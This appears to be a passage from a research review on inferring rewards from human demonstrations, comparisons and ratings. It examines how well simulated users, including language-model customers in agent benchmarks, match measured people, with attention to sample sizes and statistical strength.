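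Ghosal and colleagues also claim to prove that if a person is optimal, the true reward is a best fit for any assumed β. But their proof drops the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the two-hill example contradicts the claim. In that example, a learner that assumed β = 1 watched an optimal expert and inferred that hill B was worth −1 instead of 0.8. Underestimating β is usually safer than overestimating it, but it can still distort the inferred reward.

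Fitting β also helped with some biased users, although no value of β describes them exactly. For simulated users who were both short-sighted and too focused on the largest single reward, normalised regret was 0.37 with the default β and 0.11 with the fitted one. A learner that knew the exact biases had a regret of 0.05. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the gap between 0.11 and 0.05 could be due to chance.

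Fitting β made little difference for optimistic users. The best-fitting β hardly varied between rewards for short-sighted users, but it varied considerably for optimists, so a value measured on the calibration rewards could be wrong for an optimist's next reward. The same problem could arise with real people if their β changes when they switch from an assigned reward to their own goals.

### When comparisons reveal more than demonstrations

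In the simulations, a demonstration revealed more than a choice between two trajectories only when users were fairly rational. At low β, the best comparison was more informative than the best demonstration, even though a demonstrator chooses among all possible trajectories and users were equally rational in both.

A small example shows why. Suppose each user wants exactly one of four equally likely things: more heat, less heat, more light or less light. In a demonstration, the user picks one of ten actions: turning the heat up or down, turning the light up or down, or one of six actions that make no difference to anyone. The action they want is worth 1, its opposite is worth −1, and the rest are worth 0. In a comparison, the robot asks only whether to turn the heat up or down. The table gives the mutual information between the user's choice and what they want.

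| | β = 0.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators who pick one of the six pointless actions | 59% | 21% |
| Information from one demonstration | 0.025 nats | 0.79 nats |
| Information from one comparison | 0.055 nats | 0.34 nats |

At β = 0.5, most demonstrators pick a pointless action, from which the robot learns nothing. The comparison excludes those actions. At β = 3, the robot can usually learn from a demonstration both what the user cares about and which way to turn it, but half of all users don't care about the heat, so they answer the comparison at random.

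Ghosal and colleagues use this result to criticise the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the estimate with comparisons, as Palan and colleagues do. Ghosal and colleagues also tested learners that choose which kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, users had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stop signals. Using the correct values to choose requests was particularly important there, because a learner that assumed β = 1 for all three underestimated how reliable the comparisons were. In another simulation, where the learner overestimated β for all three kinds of feedback, using the correct values to interpret the feedback mattered more.

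### Seven people on the same grid

Ghosal and colleagues then recruited seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. To test each reward, the experimenters fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four, which gave five trials per person and 35 in total.

When the learner used demonstrations, fitting β gave significantly lower regret than assuming β = 1 (p = 0.02). The advantage was especially large when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). With comparisons alone, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34). People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so there was little noise for a fitted β to capture.

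The simulated ranking of the two learners therefore held where people made frequent mistakes. But the experimenters had deliberately made demonstrations hard. The grid ran at six steps a second, and if a participant didn't press a key in time, their marker kept moving in its last direction. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could find the better trajectory by adding up points, because the screen showed the points for each colour and how many steps each trajectory spent on it. Comparisons might be much harder for people who have to judge trajectories by their own, less precise wishes.

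The participants gave no stop signals. The experiment also didn't test whether comparisons become less informative than demonstrations as people become more rational. Testing this would require measuring the same kinds of feedback at several levels of rationality, for example by slowing the grid down.

### Two models of how people judge clips

Knox and colleagues studied preferences between pairs of clips, not demonstrations. Most work on learning from preferences assumes that people compare the total reward earned within each clip, which Knox and colleagues call its partial return. They propose that people instead compare how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, this shortfall, which they call the clip's regret, is

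clip regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

V is the total reward someone would get by acting optimally from a given state onward. Both models use the Boltzmann formula to turn the difference between two clips into a probability of preferring one of them.

Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The first clip leaves the van three steps from the destination and the second leaves it seven steps away, so their regrets are 0 and 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

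In the simulations, both models used the true reward to generate preferences over the same clips in 100 random delivery maps. A learner using the same model then inferred the reward from each set of preferences. The regret model produced near-optimal policies in more maps than the other model at every dataset size, with and without noise in the preferences. The advantage was significant at the 5% level in 86% of the comparisons.

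Each learner had the correct model of its own simulated users, so the test showed how much could be learned from people's preferences if they followed each model. It didn't establish which model people follow. Part of the difference arises because, as in the maze example, partial returns can't distinguish a penalty for every step from a bonus.

With real preferences, both learners received the same data, which neither model had generated. Fifty people recruited online made 1,812 choices about clips from a single map. On held-out choices, the regret model had a log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person made, so neither model predicted individual choices well.

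The experimenters then divided the choices into batches and learned a reward from each. With about 18 to 90 choices per batch, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always reached it, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. The ranking from the simulations therefore held, but with enough data the difference had little practical effect.

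The choice of clips also affected the result. Knox and colleagues collected a second set of preferences solely to help the partial-return model, because without them it performed worse than a random policy. All 50 people judged clips from one map with one assigned reward, so the study can't show whether the ranking holds for people across the varied maps in the simulation.

### Operators who can't watch every robot

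In the fleet experiment by Swamy and colleagues, each robot tries to reach a goal in a video game while avoiding hazards. The operator can take over one robot at a time. The learner watches which of four robots the operator chooses, infers a score for how much each situation needs help, and then chooses for the operator in a fleet of 12. It assumes that the operator chooses a robot with probability proportional to the exponential of that robot's score.

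The simulated operator was a program trained to play the game. Its true score for a robot was the extra reward it expected to earn by taking over. Swamy and colleagues compared their learner with a simpler one that classified each robot separately as needing help or not. If two robots are in trouble and the operator can help only one, the simpler learner wrongly treats the other as a robot that needs no help. In the fleet of 12, their learner agreed with the operator's true first choice 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler one. It also earned more reward than the simpler learner, though slightly less than using the operator's true scores.

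The 12 human participants never used the simpler learner, so the study doesn't show whether that ranking holds for people. They supervised 12 robots, sometimes choosing for themselves and sometimes letting the main learner choose. The teams earned significantly more reward when the learner chose (p < 0.001).

The learner's choices were slightly worse than the operator's own in simulation, but better than the operator's own when the operators were people. The simulated operator could evaluate all 12 robots at every step, whereas people have limited attention, which is the problem the method was meant to solve. The simulation could therefore test how well the learner copied an operator's choices, but not whether people needed its help.

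The experimenters also retrained the robots on the operator's driving. In simulation, the robots learned more from situations chosen by the main learner than from those chosen by the simpler one. But with human operators, the learner's choices were only slightly better for retraining than the operators' own, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.59). Swamy and colleagues suggest that switching robots only every 15 steps may have produced too few useful examples.

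### Ratings from eight people

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used ratings as training data. Its method, R4, adjusts a reward function until it ranks clips in the same order as the rater's grades. The simulated rater divided the clips' true returns into ranges and gave every clip in a range the same grade. With these perfectly consistent grades, R4 led to faster learning or higher returns than an earlier rating method in all three tasks where the experimenters collected the grades before training.

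Eight people then rated clips. Seven watched a robot arm reaching for a target, and six watched a one-legged robot hopping. The experimenters trained each method on 100 ratings per person and scored the resulting policies by the task's true reward. R4 again scored higher, with average returns of −28 against −45 for the arm and 1,410 against 724 for the hopper. In the arm task, R4 did slightly better with simulated ratings than with human ones.

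People used between 4 and 12 grades and often gave different grades to clips with similar returns. An analysis in the same paper shows that R4 can still recover the correct order despite this variation if better clips receive higher grades on average. Random errors tend to cancel out, but a consistent tendency to give worse clips higher grades would not.

The instructions made such a tendency unlikely. For instance, they ranked several hops above one, and one hop above standing briefly and falling. The experimenters suggest that some of the variation reflects preferences that the true reward leaves out. But they scored the policies by that reward, so capturing those preferences would not have raised a learner's score.

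### What seven or eight people can confirm

A study of only seven people can confirm a large difference between two methods if it is consistent across people. If the methods are equally good, the probability that all seven people do better with the same one is 1.6%. The probability of a split at least as uneven as six to one is 12.5%, so a single exception makes the result non-significant in a simple count.

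A test that also uses the size of each difference is only slightly more sensitive. With seven people, a paired t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.3 times the standard deviation across people. If the differences are normally distributed, an advantage of that size means the better method does better for about nine people in ten. Smaller advantages will often go undetected, so the p-value of 0.34 for comparisons in the grid study does not show that fitting β makes no difference there.

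Ghosal and colleagues also treated the 35 trials as independent when they calculated their p-values. If the advantage of fitting β had a correlation of 0.5 between trials by the same person, the p-value would rise from 0.02 to about 0.2 for demonstrations, and from 0.0001 to about 0.04 for a learner that chose its own questions. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but the calculation suggests that the second result is more secure.

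Two methods can also rank in the same order in simulation and with people by chance. If they were equally good for people, this would happen half the time. Agreement on the order of several methods would be stronger evidence, but R4 was compared with four other methods in simulation and only one with people.

A method that works for all eight people in a random sample could still fail for up to 31% of the population, at 95% confidence. Participants are also rarely a random sample. Seven of the eight raters in the R4 study had expertise in computing, so even unanimous results from them would be weak evidence about how the method works for people without it.

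## How closely simulated users match measured people

The human studies described so far tested learning methods. Researchers can also test the simulated users themselves by measuring people on the same task. They might check whether simulated behaviour looks human, whether it has the same distribution as human behaviour, or whether simulated users rank competing systems in the same order as people would.

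A simulator can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose half of a shop's customers give their order number right away and half give it only when asked. AI agent A helps 60% of both kinds of customer. Agent B helps 90% of the first kind but only 20% of the second, or 55% overall. If every simulated customer gives the number right away, each conversation could look real, but the distribution of customers is wrong and B appears to beat A by 90% to 60%. A simulator with the right distribution but stilted wording would look artificial and still rank the agents correctly, provided the wording didn't affect how well the agents did.

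Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, recommend that simulated users do only what the intended users might do, cover the full range of that behavior, and include outliers instead of just copying the average. The simulator that always gives the order number meets only the first recommendation.

### Fitting a simulation to five people

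*Beyond Heuristics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot that walks behind a person and steadies them with a strap around the pelvis. A realistic simulation would let engineers test the robot's controls before risking a patient's safety. Earlier simulations set the stiffness of such straps by trial and error, so Yang and colleagues estimated it from measurements.

The researchers modeled the strap as a spring and a damper in each of six directions, three for movement and three for rotation, which gives 12 parameters. They recorded five people moving in the strap, replayed each person's motion in the simulation, and searched for the parameters that made the simulated strap move like the real one. For each person, they ran the search five times on each of two recordings, which gave ten fits.

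They then split the variation in each parameter into two parts:

ln(fit r for person s) = μ + bₛ + εₛᵣ

Here μ is the overall average, bₛ is how far person s differs from it, and εₛᵣ is the remaining variation between fits for the same person. If σ_B and σ_W are the standard deviations of b and ε, the share of the variation that lies between people is

intraclass correlation = σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_W²)

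Yang and colleagues classed a parameter as shareable, meaning that one value would do for everyone, when the 95% confidence interval for this share was entirely below 0.5. They classed seven of the 12 parameters as shareable and recommend adjusting the other five for each new person.

The "within-person" part of this split comes from repeated searches on two recordings, so it doesn't measure how a person changes from day to day. A low share can mean that people are alike or that the search results vary too much to distinguish them. For example, if σ_B is 0.5 and σ_W is 0.7, the share is 0.34. A better search that cut σ_W to 0.2 would raise the share to 0.86, even though the differences between people would be the same.

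Two of the seven shareable parameters show the problem. The 95% interval for the strap's vertical stiffness runs from 377 to 39,400 newtons per metre, a factor of about 100. The interval for one rotational stiffness is narrow, from 15.0 to 15.3, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is because the search stopped at its lower limit of 15.

Anyone who fits a population of reward parameters to people has to make a similar split, because fitted values vary both with real differences between people and with errors in the fits. With σ_B = 0.5 and σ_W = 0.7, single fits would have a standard deviation of 0.86, so simulated users drawn directly from them would vary much more than real people. Giving every simulated user the average value would make them vary too little.

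### Predicting a person left out of the fit

To test the shared values on new people, Yang and colleagues left out each of the five people in turn and simulated that person with the average parameters of the other four, keeping the person's own measured movement limits. The error in the strap's position was on average 6.5% higher than with the person's own best fit. The fitting objective, which also includes velocity errors, was 7.4% higher.

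For one person, the average of the other people's parameters worked slightly better than the person's own fitted parameters. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a flat cost landscape, in which quite different parameters reproduce the motion about equally well. The test is therefore better evidence that the simulation can predict a new person's motion than that people share the same parameters. The same ambiguity arises in reward learning when several rewards explain a demonstration.

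Yang and colleagues then simulated a sixth person walking with the robot, using the average parameters of the first five. The simulated strap's side-to-side movement had a spread of 8.4 mm, close to the measured 9.8 mm, but its vertical spread was only about half the measured one. The robot reduced the knee's range of motion by 5.4 degrees in both simulation and reality, but the ankle's range rose by 2.7 degrees in reality and fell by 0.8 degrees in simulation. The team tested only two alternatives to the fitted strap, one extremely loose and one extremely stiff. The loose strap predicted the change at the hip almost as well as the fitted one.

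Testing a fitting method on five people can show that it works at all, but reveals little about how a population varies. If a parameter is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. A sixth person has a one in three chance of falling outside the range of the first five. A group that makes up a fifth of the population has a 33% chance of being absent from the sample.

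These figures assume a random sample of the people who will use the robot. The participants were healthy and aged 21 to 40, but the robot is meant for people with poor balance.

### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had a much larger human sample. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop by looking up and changing records. A language model normally plays the customer, but they recruited 451 people in the United States to do so instead, with three conversations for each of 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

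To measure how closely each model matched people, they built the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores out of 100. Four of the scores concern behaviour: communication style, how customers give information, how they ask for or offer clarification, and how they react to errors. For each measured habit, such as the share of messages containing a polite phrase, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

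where M is the model's rate and H is the human rate. For example, 49.0% of messages from GPT-4o were polite, compared with 15.3% of messages from people, which gives a score of 48.

The fifth score concerns how often the agent succeeds. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compute

calibration error = Σᵢ wᵢ |simulated success rateᵢ − human success rateᵢ|

where wᵢ is the share of tasks at level i. They subtract this error from 1 and multiply by 100. The sixth score measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The table shows some of the results, with a comparison between separate groups of people in the first row.

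| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
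| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models but was still well below the human score. More capable models were not reliably more faithful. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 13 points higher than the newer and more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, although fidelity tended to rise with capability within the GPT series.

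The models were generally wordier, more polite and more cooperative than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one task, a person typed just a name and postcode when asked for them and took eight turns to arrange a return. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. With four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, the agent succeeded less often than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

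The simulated feedback was also too positive. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants, it overestimated how human-like the agent was by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%. Yet it was slightly less likely than the participants to consider the task complete. The participants also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check, which looks at the final state of the records. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful. They may have missed some of the agent's errors, so their judgement isn't necessarily right, but a researcher who treats the check as the user's true reward is measuring something different from satisfaction.

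A single index can hide where a simulator is accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human calibration error of 0.081 even though its behaviour was among the least human-like. The behaviour scores compare averages, so they don't fully test the distribution of behaviour across customers. A simulator in which every customer is polite in 15.3% of messages would get the same politeness score as one in which 15.3% of customers are always polite and the rest never are.

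### Accuracy for different groups of speakers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined whether one simulated customer can represent different groups of people. They used 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o also played the simulated customer, and they rated each task's difficulty by how many of five simulated runs succeeded. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did four tasks each.

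The agent succeeded with US participants 45.2% of the time, close to its 50% success rate with simulated users. These averages were close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where every simulated run had failed, and with only 39% on tasks where the simulated success rate was 60%.

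This pattern may come partly from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of failing all five, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. A new set of simulated runs would show how much of the gap remains. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by basing difficulty on the average across all their simulators.

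Among US participants, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The difference in success remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. All the Standard American English speakers in the study were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups.

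The table compares participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries.

| Group | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Chance differences also increase the calibration error, especially in small groups. The smallest group, African American Vernacular English speakers aged 55 and over, had 22 people, or about 15 conversations at each level of difficulty. With a sample this small, even a perfect simulator would have an error of about 10 points. The two full dialect groups were several times larger, so chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between them.

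Changing the simulator's instructions reduced calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, the error fell by 4.9 points for African American Vernacular English speakers and rose by 2.4 for Standard American English speakers. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and location reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and location increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6. Zhou and colleagues asked a model to behave more like the people they had measured. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed too much uncertainty, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

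The simulation was also misleading about why conversations failed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. A developer who relied on the simulation might therefore work on the agent's execution and neglect its handling of misunderstandings.

### When people can't tell the difference

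Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, reached a more favourable result with simulated programmers. They selected 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions of people working with AI coding agents. For each task, a language model played the user, guided by an analysis of the original user's goals, constraints and reasons for intervening. After each turn by a new coding agent, the simulated user either sent a message or stayed silent.

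Four annotators then compared pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and picked the one they thought was real. They chose the simulated session in 46% of 312 judgements (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). Guessing would give 50%, so they couldn't reliably tell the difference. However, the interval is also consistent with annotators being right almost 60% of the time. It also treats all 312 judgements as independent, although they came from four people and 52 tasks.

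This result is compatible with the gaps that Zhou and colleagues found, partly because an annotator sees only two sessions at a time. Suppose one real user in ten loses patience and no simulated user ever does. Even an annotator who always recognises impatience as human would have to guess in the other 90% of pairs. They would mistake the simulated user for the human in 45% of all pairs, even though the simulation omits a tenth of the population.

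The simulators also had different information. Wu and colleagues' simulator followed a particular person's recorded requests, whereas the simulated customers had only a task description and had to invent everything else. The coding sessions were also unusually clear, since Wu and colleagues kept fewer than 1% of the recordings, choosing those with recognisable goals and checkable results. Even so, the simulated programmers conveyed only about 71% to 74% of the original users' requests, by a weighted measure, so a session can look human and still omit part of what the person wanted.

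### Whether realistic users give the right ranking

None of these three language-model studies tested whether simulated users rank agents as people do. Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each gave people only one agent. Wu and colleagues ranked seven coding agents but had no human ranking to compare with theirs.

*EIBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle emotional conversations, includes a human ranking. People talked to two models at a time and chose the better one. The rankings from two simulators correlated at 0.82 and 0.70 with the human ranking, but at 0.93 with each other. Simulators can therefore share errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

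*AutoSim* (2026) compared a simulated user's ranking of 12 search systems with the ranking by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66, so the two rankings agreed on about 83% of pairs of systems. With only 12 systems, the confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 0.90, or from about 65% to 95% of pairs.

*SimEval-IR* (2026) examines whether more realistic simulated searchers rank search systems more accurately. In data pooled from two collections of searches, simulators whose click distributions were closer to people's tended to be more accurate (the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.43). A classifier-based realism score had almost no correlation with accuracy in the pooled data (0.09), though the correlation was 0.51 in one collection. The reference ranking came from judgements of document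 relevance, not from people using the systems, so these results are only indirect evidence about users.

### Testing simulated demonstrators

The language-model studies test conversational agents, not reward inference from demonstrations. Excessive politeness, for example, has no equivalent in a simulated demonstrator that uses a formula to move a marker around a grid. No comparable recent study appears to check simulated demonstrators against measured people and test whether a reward learner infers the same rewards from both.

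The closest evidence comes from imitation learning, where a robot copies behaviour without inferring a reward. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices, using both artificial and human demonstrations. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that testing only on artificial ones may favour algorithms that do badly on human demonstrations.

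*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) reports a similar gap for robots controlled by models that combine vision and language. Across three sets of tasks, models trained on computer-generated demonstrations had a success rate of 56.7%, compared with 97.7% for those trained on the same number of human demonstrations. All the demonstrations used were successful. In one set of tasks, limiting the speed and rotation of the generated movements to human levels raised success from 55.3% to 60.2%, so matching these features of human movement closed only 4.9 points of a 42.5-point gap.

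Some of these failures may matter more than others to a reward learner. Unrealistic speed won't affect the inferred reward if the learner's features ignore speed. An error that looks like a different goal will affect it, as probably happened when Hong and colleagues' players landed short of the pad. An overall index of human likeness would be a poor guide to which failures matter, because it counts differences that don't affect the inferred reward and may miss one that does.

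The design of the conversational studies is easier to apply to reward learning than their numbers are. Researchers could assign known rewards to people and to simulated demonstrators, run several reward learners on demonstrations from both, and compare the learners' regrets and rankings. They should fit the simulated demonstrators to one set of people and test them on another, as Yang and colleagues did on a small scale and Zhou and colleagues recommend. They should also report errors separately for different groups, as Seshadri and colleagues did.

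Like any test with assigned rewards, this one would leave out people's own goals. The customer-service studies have the same limitation, since someone returning an imaginary air purifier has less reason to get impatient than someone returning one they paid for.
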